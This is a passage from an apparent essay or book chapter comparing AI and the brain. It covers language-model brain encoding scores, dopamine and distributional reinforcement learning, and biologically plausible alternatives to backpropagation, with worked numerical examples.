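In *next-word training*, a model gives every possible next word a probability at each point in a text. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the word that came next. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a story in which a man with a camera throws down some cookies to entice something. GPT-2 gave the next word, "monkeys", a probability of 0.82, so the loss for that word is 0.20. With a probability of 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6.

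Listeners may anticipate upcoming words, and people can certainly guess them when asked. Goldstein and colleagues had 50 people guess each of the 5,113 words in a podcast from the ten words before it. On average they were right 28 per cent of the time, while guessing "the" every time would have scored 6 per cent. Showing that people do this during ordinary listening is harder. The brain responds more strongly to an unexpected word about 400 milliseconds after it begins, but this could be because the word is hard to fit into the sentence, not because a prediction failed. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* accepts that prediction affects this response but suggests that comprehension involves both predicting words and fitting them into the sentence.

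Predictive coding is a theory of cortical circuits. *Language Processing as Cue Integration* describes the classic version, Rao and Ballard's model of vision, in which feedback connections carry predictions down to lower areas and upward connections carry only the remaining error. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* applies the theory to language, with levels for sounds, syllables, words, phrases and meaning. In a transformer, by contrast, activity passes from each layer to the next, and the only prediction error is the one computed at the output during training.

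A brain could predict words without having circuits dedicated to prediction errors, or use predictive coding to process sounds without predicting whole words. Even a brain that both predicts words and uses predictive coding might have learned language in some way other than next-word training.

### Word prediction and brain scores

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. In the first, people read short passages in an MRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In the second, people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read sentences one word at a time. In the third, people listened to five-minute stories in a scanner. The researchers used only the parts of each person's brain that responded more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, and they divided every encoding score by the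 noise ceiling.

The largest version of GPT-2 reached nearly 100 per cent of the ceiling on both sets of reading data and 32 per cent on the stories. The ceilings were low, however. For the passages, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so a model that reached it would account for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the recordings.

Across the 43 models, fit to the brain had a correlation of 0.44 with skill at predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, but did not correlate with skill at other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Schrimpf and colleagues inferred that evolution and learning have tuned the brain's language system for prediction. They also compared engineers' search for better designs to selective breeding, and suggested that it was rapidly converging on architectures that capture key aspects of how the brain processes language. This applies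 the five-step argument's idea of convergence to language. But much of the fit didn't depend on training, since the largest GPT-2 still averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling with random weights.

The models in that study differed in size, design and training data. Caucheteux and King (2022) had more control in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* because they trained over 30 small transformers on the same text and tested each one at 100 stages of training. The brain data came from 102 people who read 400 Dutch sentences during both functional MRI and MEG. Models that were better at predicting words matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.57 for MRI and 0.77 for MEG.

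More accurate models matched the brain recordings better only up to a point. The best match to the MRI data came from models that predicted 32 per cent of words correctly, and the best match to the MEG data came from models that predicted 43 per cent. The most accurate models reached 46 per cent and matched both kinds of recording significantly less well. Vision models show a similar pattern, and Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues made the corresponding claim about language models in the title of their 2025 paper, *From language to cognition: How LLMs outgrow the human language network*.

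*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reports that training improved the fit of every type of model tested but, contrary to the trend in other studies, skill at predicting words was a poor guide to which model would fit best. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, fit brain data better than GPT-2 in most of the language network.

### Brain activity before a word begins

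Goldstein and colleagues looked directly for signs that the brain anticipates upcoming words. Nine people with epilepsy, with 1,339 electrodes between them, listened to the podcast without being asked to guess what came next. The researchers represented each word with a *static embedding*, a list of numbers that stays the same wherever the word appears. A regression on these embeddings predicted activity at 160 electrodes better than chance, starting as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, activity beforehand matched that prediction, and activity afterwards matched the word that people heard.

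*Contextual embeddings*, which a language model computes afresh for each occurrence of a word, worked better still, predicting activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere. They can distinguish a shot with a camera from a shot at a bar. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models don't share the same internal mechanisms but do share three principles: they predict the next word, register surprise when it arrives, and represent words in context.

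A regression can produce the early signal even if the listener anticipates nothing, because neighbouring words depend on each other. If a word is "Holmes", the word before it was quite likely "Sherlock", so a regression given "Holmes" can predict the brain's earlier response to "Sherlock".

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the speech and the static embeddings of the words, neither of which can anticipate anything. Upcoming words still "predicted" the sounds and embeddings that came before them. The effect was stronger when the upcoming word was easy for GPT-2 to predict, a pattern that researchers had taken as a further sign of anticipation. Both results also held for the podcast that Goldstein's group had used. That group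 had tried to rule out such dependencies, for example by removing repeated word pairs, but the effect in the speech sounds remained after these corrections.

Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that listeners anticipate words. They suggest that a convincing test would have to find more information about the next word in brain activity than in the preceding words and sounds. Their tests did not cover GPT-2's wrong guesses, which are probably Goldstein's most persuasive evidence. However, GPT-2 bases its guesses on the preceding words, so even a wrong guess carries information about them, and the same problem could arise.

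### Useful features without prediction

Even if listeners anticipate words, that may not be why language models fit brain data. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that next-word training is one way among others to discover generally useful features of language, such as parts of speech, topics, and which person a pronoun refers to. Its main advantage is that almost any text can serve as training data. A model with many such features will fit brain data well if the brain represents them too, whatever the brain uses them for.

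One study used 97 representations from language models, translation models, static embeddings and programs that label grammar to predict brain scans of five people who had listened to about five hours of podcasts. Representations that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the scans better, with a correlation of 0.85, much as in the earlier studies. But how well a representation predicted the scans correlated about as strongly, at 0.86, with how well it predicted the other 96 representations, which is a measure of how general its features are.

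The fit also had a correlation of 0.78 with how well a representation predicted the internal representations of a model that translates English into German. None of the five people spoke fluent German, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that they understood the podcasts by translating them. Antonello and Huth argue that the correlation with next-word prediction is no better as evidence of how the brain works. The German result also weakens Schrimpf and colleagues' case that next-word prediction is special, because they hadn't tested translation among their other tasks.

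Antonello and Huth then compared layers within the small version of GPT-2, which has twelve. The last layer is best at predicting the next word. If the brain represents its predictions, this layer should account for some brain activity that the others don't. The ninth layer fitted brain activity best, and adding the twelfth to it explained nothing more anywhere in the cortex.

This counts against the idea that the scans contain finished guesses about the next word, although functional MRI may be too slow and coarse to detect them. The brain could still have *learned* language by predicting, since GPT-2's ninth layer also got its features from next-word training. Antonello and Huth consider this looser version of the theory too vague to test. They argue that encoding scores don't currently support prediction in the brain, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

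Their explanation fits premise 3, that hard problems have few good solutions. Several kinds of training produce features that the brain seems to share, just as sparse coding and object classification both produce edge detectors. But if the features come from the structure of language, finding them in both a model and a brain is weak evidence about how either learned them.

### Drift, sentence position and word meaning

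Some of the fit may have even simpler causes. Brain scan signals drift slowly, so the responses to neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. Suppose the signal in one voxel is 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 for the four sentences of one passage, and 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 for those of another. If researchers shuffle the sentences and the third one from each passage ends up in the test set, a program can predict both test responses perfectly by averaging the responses on either side, without using any information about the sentences. If they hold out a whole passage instead, the program has no neighbouring responses to average.

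Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that earlier studies had shuffled their data in this way. With shuffled data, a trivial feature that captured only the drift beat the language models and accounted for most of what they explained. When the team held out continuous stretches of data instead, untrained models explained nothing beyond the effects of sentence length and position in the passage, which may be why random weights had seemed to work so well. Trained models did better, but sentence length, sentence position and static embeddings accounted for most of their score. Context and sentence structure added only a little.

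The rate at which words arrive is another possible confound, because the brain responds to each word and a model's activity also changes with each word. Jia could detect the timing of words in two of three main datasets without a language model. Partly for this reason, Jia's study used strict controls. Of 414 model scores, 196 beat a simple baseline, but none also beat controls such as the model's own activity shifted in time.

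Jia's result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 35 of the 414 scores were positive, whereas many other groups find small but reliable positive scores. Jia's processed recordings may therefore have been poorly suited to the question. Repeated recordings from one dataset passed a test of whether brains resemble each other, but recordings of different people hearing a podcast did not. Jia doesn't present the result as a general conclusion about language models.

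*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided the shuffling problem by holding out whole ten-minute runs. The study used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. In all three languages, static embeddings from FastText predicted brain activity as well as or better than mBERT, a transformer trained on many languages.

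Context still made some difference. Because FastText and mBERT differ in many ways, Yang and colleagues also compared mBERT's last layer with its input layer, which holds static embeddings. In the English data, the last layer explained additional activity in 46 of 416 brain regions, and the input layer in none. The study may underestimate the effect of context, since the story has simple grammar and mBERT saw only one sentence at a time. As in Antonello and Huth's study, the layers that were better at predicting words did not fit the brain best.

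### Representation or algorithm

The same recordings of *The Little Prince* allowed an unusually clean test of what brain scores measure. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared two models with the same architecture and number of parameters. About 90 per cent of LLaMA-2's training text was in English, while Baichuan2 learned mostly from Chinese. The scores below are fractions of the noise ceiling:

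| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Differences between the scanners can't explain the reversal, because both models were tested on the same recordings. The two models use essentially the same algorithm and differ mainly in what they learned, so the score depends heavily on learned content. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model shares representations with the brain, but poor evidence that it shares an algorithm. Guo and colleagues claim only shared representations. They also cite an experiment in which Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to generate sentences that drove or suppressed activity in people's language areas. That is better evidence for shared representations than a correlation, because the model's predictions had to hold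 for new sentences that the researchers chose for their effect.

The best case for a shared algorithm comes from timing. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For nine layers spread through each model, it measured how long after the start of a word the layer best matched the brain's activity. Deeper layers matched later responses. Averaged over nine of the models, the correlation between depth and time was 0.99, and untrained models showed no such order.

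In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 (not statistically significant) with 14 million parameters to 0.96 with 12 billion. In another model, it rose from 0.19 with no context to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context, and most of the gain came from the first 50 words. The order was about as clear for the most surprising quarter of words (0.83) as for the most expected quarter (0.92), so success at predicting a particular word doesn't explain the order.

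Raugel and colleagues infer that brains and language models follow a similar computational path. A similar path comes closer to a shared algorithm than a high encoding score does, because it concerns the order of intermediate results. But the same order appeared both in transformers and in models not built around attention, such as Mamba, which carries a running summary from word to word. These designs combine information by quite different steps, so a high score on a measure that both do well on can't show which steps the brain takes. Almost any system that first recognises a word and then relates it to its context might show the same order.

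None of this shows whether the shared information matters for language skill. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to find out by removing it. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model further, aiming to make them useless for predicting brain scans while keeping them as good at predicting words as before. A control group of models had the same training with the scans in the wrong order, so there was no real link to the brain to remove. Merlin and Toneva then tested both groups on more than 200 language tasks.

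The models that had lost their fit to the brain did worse overall. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but weak for GPT-2. Averaged over all the models, it wasn't significant for any single area of language, such as syntax or meaning. The result is still useful evidence that brain scores reflect linguistic information as well as drift and sentence position, because removing the fit should have done little harm if they reflected only those two.

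This result doesn't show that a model must resemble the brain to be good at language. Training a model to discard whatever predicts the scans will also discard features it needs for language, such as word meaning. The control doesn't rule this out, because training with shuffled scans didn't target any useful features. A stricter control would remove the information that predicts another rich source, such as the German translation model. If that did just as much damage, the loss would not be specific to the brain.

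These studies therefore establish a partial resemblance between the representations in language models and those in the brain. The meanings of individual words account for much of the match, and context adds less. Premise 2 still lacks evidence about algorithms, including how people learn language. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that language models and human learners receive very different amounts and kinds of language. An encoding score compares an adult brain with a trained model, so it cannot show whether a child's brain improves by anything like gradient descent on next-word errors.

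## Reward prediction errors and dopamine

Researchers studying reward learning can compare a step of the learning algorithm itself with brain activity, which the language studies could not do. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain change their firing when a reward is better or worse than expected. This change closely resembles the error that temporal-difference learning uses to correct its predictions.

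### How the error moves from the reward to the cue

Temporal-difference learning gives every situation, or state, a value V, which is the total reward expected from there on. Each time the learner moves to a new state, it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward received along the way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects the old value by a fraction α of the error:

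V(state) ← V(state) + αδ

Suppose a light comes on and, after a pause, a monkey gets juice worth 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ and α equal 1 and all values start at 0. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
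| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is a surprise, which raises the value of the pause to 1. On the second, the surprise comes when the pause begins, because the pause now has a value of 1 and the light still has a value of 0. This surprise raises the value of the light. From the third trial on, only the light is surprising, and there is no error at the time of the juice unless it fails to arrive. With a smaller α, the same shift takes many trials.

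### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

*A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) used this error to explain recordings from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory. In one experiment, monkeys reached into a covered box for a piece of apple. When they reached in unprompted, over 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fired as the hand touched the food. When they reached in because the box's door had opened, 77 per cent fired as the door opened and did not respond to the food.

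Dopamine responses also depended on timing. In another task, one light showed the monkey which lever to press and a second light signaled when to press it. In trained monkeys, dopamine neurons did not respond to the second light if it always came one second after the first, but they did if the delay varied unpredictably. The theory implies this, since a light that comes exactly when expected produces no prediction error.

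Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reported that when expected juice failed to arrive, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the cue. Nothing happened in the outside world at that moment, so the dip must reflect an internal prediction. Schultz and colleagues described the neurons as "relatively homogeneous", with 55 to 80 per cent of them responding in the same way, whether the reward was apple or juice. This fits an algorithm that sends one number to every part of the system that has to learn.

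Recordings alone can't establish that the brain learns from this signal. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* describes a more direct test, in which mice turned a wheel left or right to receive stimulation of their dopamine neurons instead of food. One direction triggered stimulation 70 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. When the experimenters swapped these probabilities without warning, the mice adjusted their choices. This shows that dopamine can drive trial-and-error learning, but the task was not designed to distinguish between reinforcement learning algorithms.

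In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) came closer to identifying the algorithm by looking for the source of the error in mice. They stimulated D1 neurons in the striatum, whose activity rises when an animal expects a reward, and the dopamine neurons responded with a burst followed by a delayed inhibition (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*). The burst reflects the current prediction and the inhibition subtracts the previous one, which gives roughly γV(next state) − V(state). The relative strength of the burst and the inhibition may set the discount factor, γ.

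The circuit did this even in mice that had learned nothing yet, so the subtraction appears to be built in. Kauê Costa, a psychologist who was not involved, cautioned that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. He also wanted evidence that the stimulation changes an animal's choices.

### Learning the whole range of rewards

The dopamine theory was two decades old when engineers developed distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the range of possible rewards and not just the average. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) reported a median score of 178 per cent of a human player's on a set of Atari games. The median is a better guide than the mean, which was 701 per cent, because an error in scoring a single game had at first raised the mean to 1,010 per cent.

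Engineers adopted distributional reinforcement learning because it worked. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) noted that there were still few theoretical reasons for using it, and that nobody knew whether it helped in tasks simpler than those given to deep networks. One suggestion was that a distribution gives a network a more stable learning target than an average does.

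Neuroscientists later used the version in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017). This version beat the first method on the same games. It has many units that each make their own prediction. Ordinary temporal-difference learning uses the same learning rate, α, for good and bad surprises, but here each unit has one rate for good surprises (positive errors), α⁺, and another for bad ones (negative errors), α⁻. The ratio of the two rates differs between units. A unit is called "optimistic" if it learns more from good surprises and "pessimistic" if it learns more from bad ones.

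The table shows where three units settle when a cue leads to one of two equally likely rewards, or always to the same one:

| Reward after the cue | Pessimistic unit (α⁻ three times α⁺) | Neutral unit (equal rates) | Optimistic unit (α⁺ three times α⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 or 6 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0 or 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

In the last row, the optimistic unit stops at 7.5 because its upward and downward corrections cancel there. A reward of 10 gives an error of 2.5, which the unit counts three times. A reward of 0 gives an error of −7.5, which it counts once. The average reward is 5 in every row, so the neutral unit can't tell the three cues apart, but the gap between the other two units can. With many more units, the predictions trace the shape of the whole distribution. (The Atari program also capped large errors, which shifts the points where units settle but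 leaves the principle unchanged.)

### The test in mice

If dopamine neurons carry the errors of such units, a single reward should produce positive errors in some neurons and negative errors in others. In the last row of the table, a reward of 6 would exceed the first two predictions and fall short of the third. Under the standard theory, every neuron should have the same reversal point, which is the reward size at which its response switches from a dip to a burst.

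*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) tested the prediction on recordings from a Harvard laboratory. Six mice had received water in seven amounts, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random on each trial. Among the 40 dopamine neurons, the lowest reversal point was between the two smallest amounts and the highest was between the two largest. When the reward was 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 significantly below it.

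Noise could not easily explain these differences, because reversal points estimated from one half of the trials had a correlation of 0.58 with those estimated from the other half. The differences also appeared within a single mouse, where the same 5-microlitre reward raised firing in 6 of 16 neurons and lowered it in 5.

In a second task, three smells signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. If every neuron predicted the average reward, the response to the 50 per cent smell should have fallen at the same point between the other two responses in every neuron. But 10 of 31 neurons responded as if that smell were better than its average reward, and 9 as if it were worse. Chance alone would have produced about 3 such neurons. Neighbouring neurons that supply the reward predictions varied in the same way.

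The model's most demanding prediction links two measurements that could otherwise be unrelated. A neuron that responds more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should also have a high reversal point, because in the model the first causes the second. Dabney and colleagues found a strong relationship of this kind. Some rival models could reproduce the varied reversal points but not this relationship.

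They then treated each neuron's reversal point as one unit's prediction and its asymmetry as that unit's learning rates, and worked out which distribution of rewards would have produced these values across all the neurons. The inferred distribution reproduced several peaks of the real one, but the same procedure failed on a simulation of the standard theory.

The test has weaknesses. The researchers made their prediction about recordings that others had already published. They analysed only the period from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the reward, to exclude an early burst that followed every reward amount. Most of the neurons came from separate sessions, and a mouse's general expectations might have differed between them, although its licking showed no sign of this.

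In 2016, Neir Eshel and colleagues analysed the variable-reward recordings and concluded that dopamine neurons share a common response function. An early study of reward probability mentioned the variation between neurons only in a footnote. Neuroscientists had evidence of this variation for years but treated it as incidental until an algorithm from engineering gave them a reason to examine it.

### Striatal circuits and discount rates

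Later work looked beyond dopamine neurons. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler and colleagues, 2024) found similar signs of distributional learning in single neurons at the front of the primate brain. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied the striatum, where the predictions should be. Some smells told mice that they would get 4 microlitres of water, and others that they would get either 2 or 6. The mice licked equally in anticipation of both, so a difference in brain activity could not simply reflect a preference. In recordings from nearly 14,000 neurons, activity differed between the fixed and variable rewards. It was also more similar for two smells that signalled the same distribution than for two that signalled different ones.

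In a further experiment, Lowet and colleagues destroyed many of the dopamine inputs on one side of the brain before training. Neurons on that side later separated fixed from variable rewards less well, which is good evidence that dopamine helps the striatum learn about the spread of rewards. But the neurons still distinguished rewarded smells from unrewarded ones, which is slightly awkward for the original theory, in which the striatum uses dopamine to learn the average reward. Enough dopamine neurons may have survived to support that learning, or information may have come from the undamaged side, but Lowet and colleagues also allow that learning the average might not need dopamine.

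Their model distinguishes two classes of neuron, which the engineers' algorithm does not. D1 neurons strengthen their connections mainly after good surprises, while D2 neurons, the striatum's other main class, do so mainly after bad ones. In the model, D1 neurons therefore cover the upper end of the reward distribution and D2 neurons the lower end. Exciting or silencing each class with light changed the animals' licking as the model predicted. A close variant based on quantiles, which generalise the median rather than the mean, fitted about as well, so the experiment supports distributional coding but does not settle its exact form.

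Dopamine neurons differ in their discount factors too. A unit that halves a reward's value for every second of delay gives 0.5 both to a reward of 1 after one second and to a reward of 2 after two seconds. Another unit, with a discount factor of 0.9, gives them 0.9 and 1.62, so using both units makes it possible to distinguish a reward's size from its delay. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice on smells that signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The discount factors of 50 dopamine neurons varied widely, and together their responses revealed when the water was due. The neurons' discount factors correlated across two tasks, which suggests that they are a stable property of each cell.

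Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, likewise describe a code for both the size and the timing of rewards. But varied discounting is a poor example of engineers having an idea first, because Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already built a model of animal learning from many small learners with different discount factors. They wanted to explain why a reward's value to an animal falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones.

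### Signals that the theory leaves out

Dopamine neurons respond to more than reward prediction errors. *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* reports on mice that chose between two levers. Dopamine signals in the dorsomedial striatum (DMS) depended on whether the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, regardless of that side's value. The same neurons also signalled prediction errors, so the result limits how much the theory explains but does not refute it.

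New stimuli also activate dopamine neurons for the first few presentations, as Schultz and colleagues acknowledged in 1997. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* proposes a reinforcement learning explanation, in which the novelty signal encourages an animal to try options it knows little about. This is plausible, but a theory becomes harder to test if it gains a new term for every anomaly. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) reviews work connecting dopamine to learned associations that go beyond value, which a single reward prediction error doesn't cover.

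Some rival theories replace the prediction error. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking back from an important event, such as a reward, to work out which earlier events probably caused it. If a light came before 90 per cent of rewards but before only 10 per cent of randomly chosen moments, it is probably a cause. In this account, known as ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event has a cause worth learning about. Another proposal is that dopamine sets the speed of learning, so it acts more like the learning rate α than the prediction error δ.

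Giving mice extra rewards between trials can distinguish ANCCR from temporal-difference learning. When the extra rewards came without warning, both the dopamine response to the original cue and the licking after it decreased. When a different cue announced them, neither changed. ANCCR doesn't predict this difference. Temporal-difference learning can predict it if the time between trials counts as a state with its own value. Unannounced rewards make that time more valuable, so the original cue signals a smaller increase in value.

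This reply depends on choosing the right states, and a theorist who can choose them freely can fit many different results. But recurrent networks trained with temporal-difference learning developed suitable states without anyone designing them, which makes the choice look less arbitrary. The circuit that Campbell and colleagues found also supports the standard theory. Namboodiri told Mesa that the circuit does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also compares the value of the current state with that of the previous one.

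### How the case does on the four questions

Distributional reinforcement learning has a stronger case for convergence, judged by the four questions, than attention, grid cells or the vision and language models. The steps of the algorithm match neural recordings without a regression that combines thousands of artificial units to imitate each neuron. Researchers also tested noise and several rival models as alternative explanations for the match. Lowet and colleagues changed the proposed mechanism in living animals and saw effects that the model predicted.

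The engineers kept unequal learning rates because their programs scored higher, not to match neurons. Those rates implied that dopamine neurons would have different reversal points, which the standard theory did not predict. An algorithm chosen to fit neurons could not have provided this test.

The case for convergence is weakest on independence, because the base method came largely from research on animal learning. Engineers can claim only the distributional refinement as their own, and even that had a counterpart in neuroscience. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, a paper by John Mikhael and Rafal Bogacz published in 2016, a year before the Atari result, described how D1 and D2 neurons could learn both the average reward and its spread. Nothing suggests that the engineers took their method from it. If they didn't, researchers in the two fields reached the idea separately,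 which makes convergence more credible but also means that neuroscience was not behind machine learning.

The match does not cover r, the reward itself. The algorithm takes r as given, but the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

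## Backpropagation and how the brain assigns credit

Dopamine neurons broadcast an error signal about reward widely across the brain. The signal can indicate that things went better than expected, but not whether a particular neuron in the cortex helped. Working out how each connection should change is called credit assignment. Nearly all modern AI does it by backpropagation, and nobody has shown that the brain does. Credit assignment is the hardest case for premise 2, the claimed resemblance to the brain, because brain-like AGI has to learn much as the brain does.

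### Backpropagation in a small network

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The input is 1 and the weights to the hidden neurons are 2 and 1, so their activities are 2 and 1. The weights from them to the output are 1 and −1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. The target is 2, which makes the output too low by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation works as follows:

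1. Each output weight changes by the learning rate times the error times the activity of its hidden neuron. The weights go from 1 and −1 to 1.2 and −0.9.
2. The error travels back through the original output weights. The first hidden neuron receives 1 × 1 = 1, so it should become more active. The second receives 1 × −1 = −1, so it should become less active.
3. Each hidden weight changes by the learning rate times this signal times the input. The weights go from 2 and 1 to 2.1 and 0.9.

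The output is now 1.2 × 2.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.71, much closer to 2. In a deeper network, step 2 repeats for every layer, and each signal is also multiplied by the slope of the neuron's response, which is 1 in this example.

### Why neuroscientists doubted it

Francis Crick and other scientists argued in 1989 that backpropagation was biologically implausible. *Brains and backprop*, a 2018 forum post, describes this as neuroscientists' main objection to deep learning since the 1980s.

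Step 2 is difficult for the brain because it uses the output weights to send errors backward. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections with the same strengths as the first, and would have to keep the two matched during learning. Backpropagation also finishes the forward calculation and stores the result before sending errors back, and the errors don't change the stored activity. In the cortex, feedback does change neurons' activity. Finally, the error signals have to be precise and can be negative, but a neuron's firing rate can't be negative.

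Another old objection was that the brain has no teacher to supply correct answers. That objection is much weaker now, because self-supervised learning doesn't need a teacher.

### Random feedback

Several proposed substitutes avoid some of these requirements. In the small network, they would send the hidden neurons these signals:

| Method | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron |
|---|---|---|
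| Backpropagation | 1 | −1 |
| Random feedback, with weights 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Predictive coding, with the output fixed at the target | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Equilibrium propagation, with a nudge of 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.97 |

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights, which don't need to match the forward weights. In the example, the second neuron gets a signal with the wrong sign, but the network can still learn because its forward weights adapt to the feedback. Whenever the output is too low, the feedback makes the second neuron more active for that kind of input, and the rule in step 1 raises the output weights of active neurons. This neuron's output weight therefore tends to drift from −1 towards a positive value, and once it is positive, the feedback has the right sign.

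Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of backpropagation, had given up for a decade on the idea that the brain could use it, and called this result a miracle. According to *Brains and backprop*, random feedback can match backpropagation if the network normalises its activity and the feedback keeps the signs of the errors. The second condition restores part of what the method was meant to remove. Fully random feedback also scaled badly, doing far worse than backpropagation when Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested it on ImageNet in 2018.

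### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

A predictive coding network gives every neuron an error of its own, which is the difference between its activity and the activity that the previous layer predicts for it. (Here the predictions run from input to output, the reverse of the usual theory of perception.) The network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors:

E = ½ Σ (activity − prediction)²

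Training fixes the small network's input at 1 and its output at 2, and the hidden neurons change until the energy is as low as possible. They settle at 2.33 and 0.67, so their errors are 0.33 and −0.33, and an error of 0.33 remains at the output. Each hidden error equals the remaining output error times the neuron's output weight, as in step 2 of backpropagation. Each synapse then changes by the error of the receiving neuron times the activity of the sending one, both of which are available near the synapse.

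James Whittington, who later helped create TEM, and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network can approximate backpropagation. Beren Millidge and colleagues later extended the result to a much wider range of network designs. The approximation is close only if the neurons' activity shifts very little before the weights change. In the example, it shifts a lot, so the signals are a third of their proper size.

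Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, keeps the movement small. It nudges the output slightly towards the target instead of fixing it there. If C is the loss and β the strength of the nudge, the network settles to the lowest point of F = E + βC, and

∂C/∂w ≈ (1/β) × (∂F/∂w with the nudge − ∂F/∂w without it)

With β = 0.01, the first hidden neuron's error settles at 0.0097. Dividing by β gives 0.97, close to the correct value of 1. If we nudge the output both towards and away from the target and take half the difference between the two results, we get 1.001.

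*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) combined the two methods to train a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million photographs. The network's top five guesses missed the correct category for 13.23 per cent of test images, compared with 12.20 per cent for the same network trained by backpropagation. Earlier predictive coding networks had scaled only to a collection with about a thirteenth as many images, at much lower resolution.

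This large advance came from making the method more like backpropagation, not more like a brain. The best version compares two nudged states, which Kerjan and colleagues concede is harder to justify from neuroscience. A version with one nudged state did nearly as well, at 14.02 per cent. Both versions still pass errors through the forward weights while the network settles. Depth is also less of an obstacle than it was. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes networks of more than 100 layers that perform competitively on simple tasks. Training a large language model this way would be a far bigger step.

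Some biological evidence supports one part of this idea, that synapses can learn from changes in activity. If an outcome changes a neuron's activity, the change can serve as the error, with a rise counting as positive and a fall as negative, so no neuron has to fire at a negative rate. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested whether synapses respond to such changes in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the incoming fibres at one rate for a tenth of a second and another for the next tenth, and drove the receiving neuron weakly or strongly to match. Going from 25 to 50 pulses a second strengthened the synapses by 42 per cent, and going from 50 to 25 weakened them by 27 per cent. Steady stimulation at either rate had no net effect.

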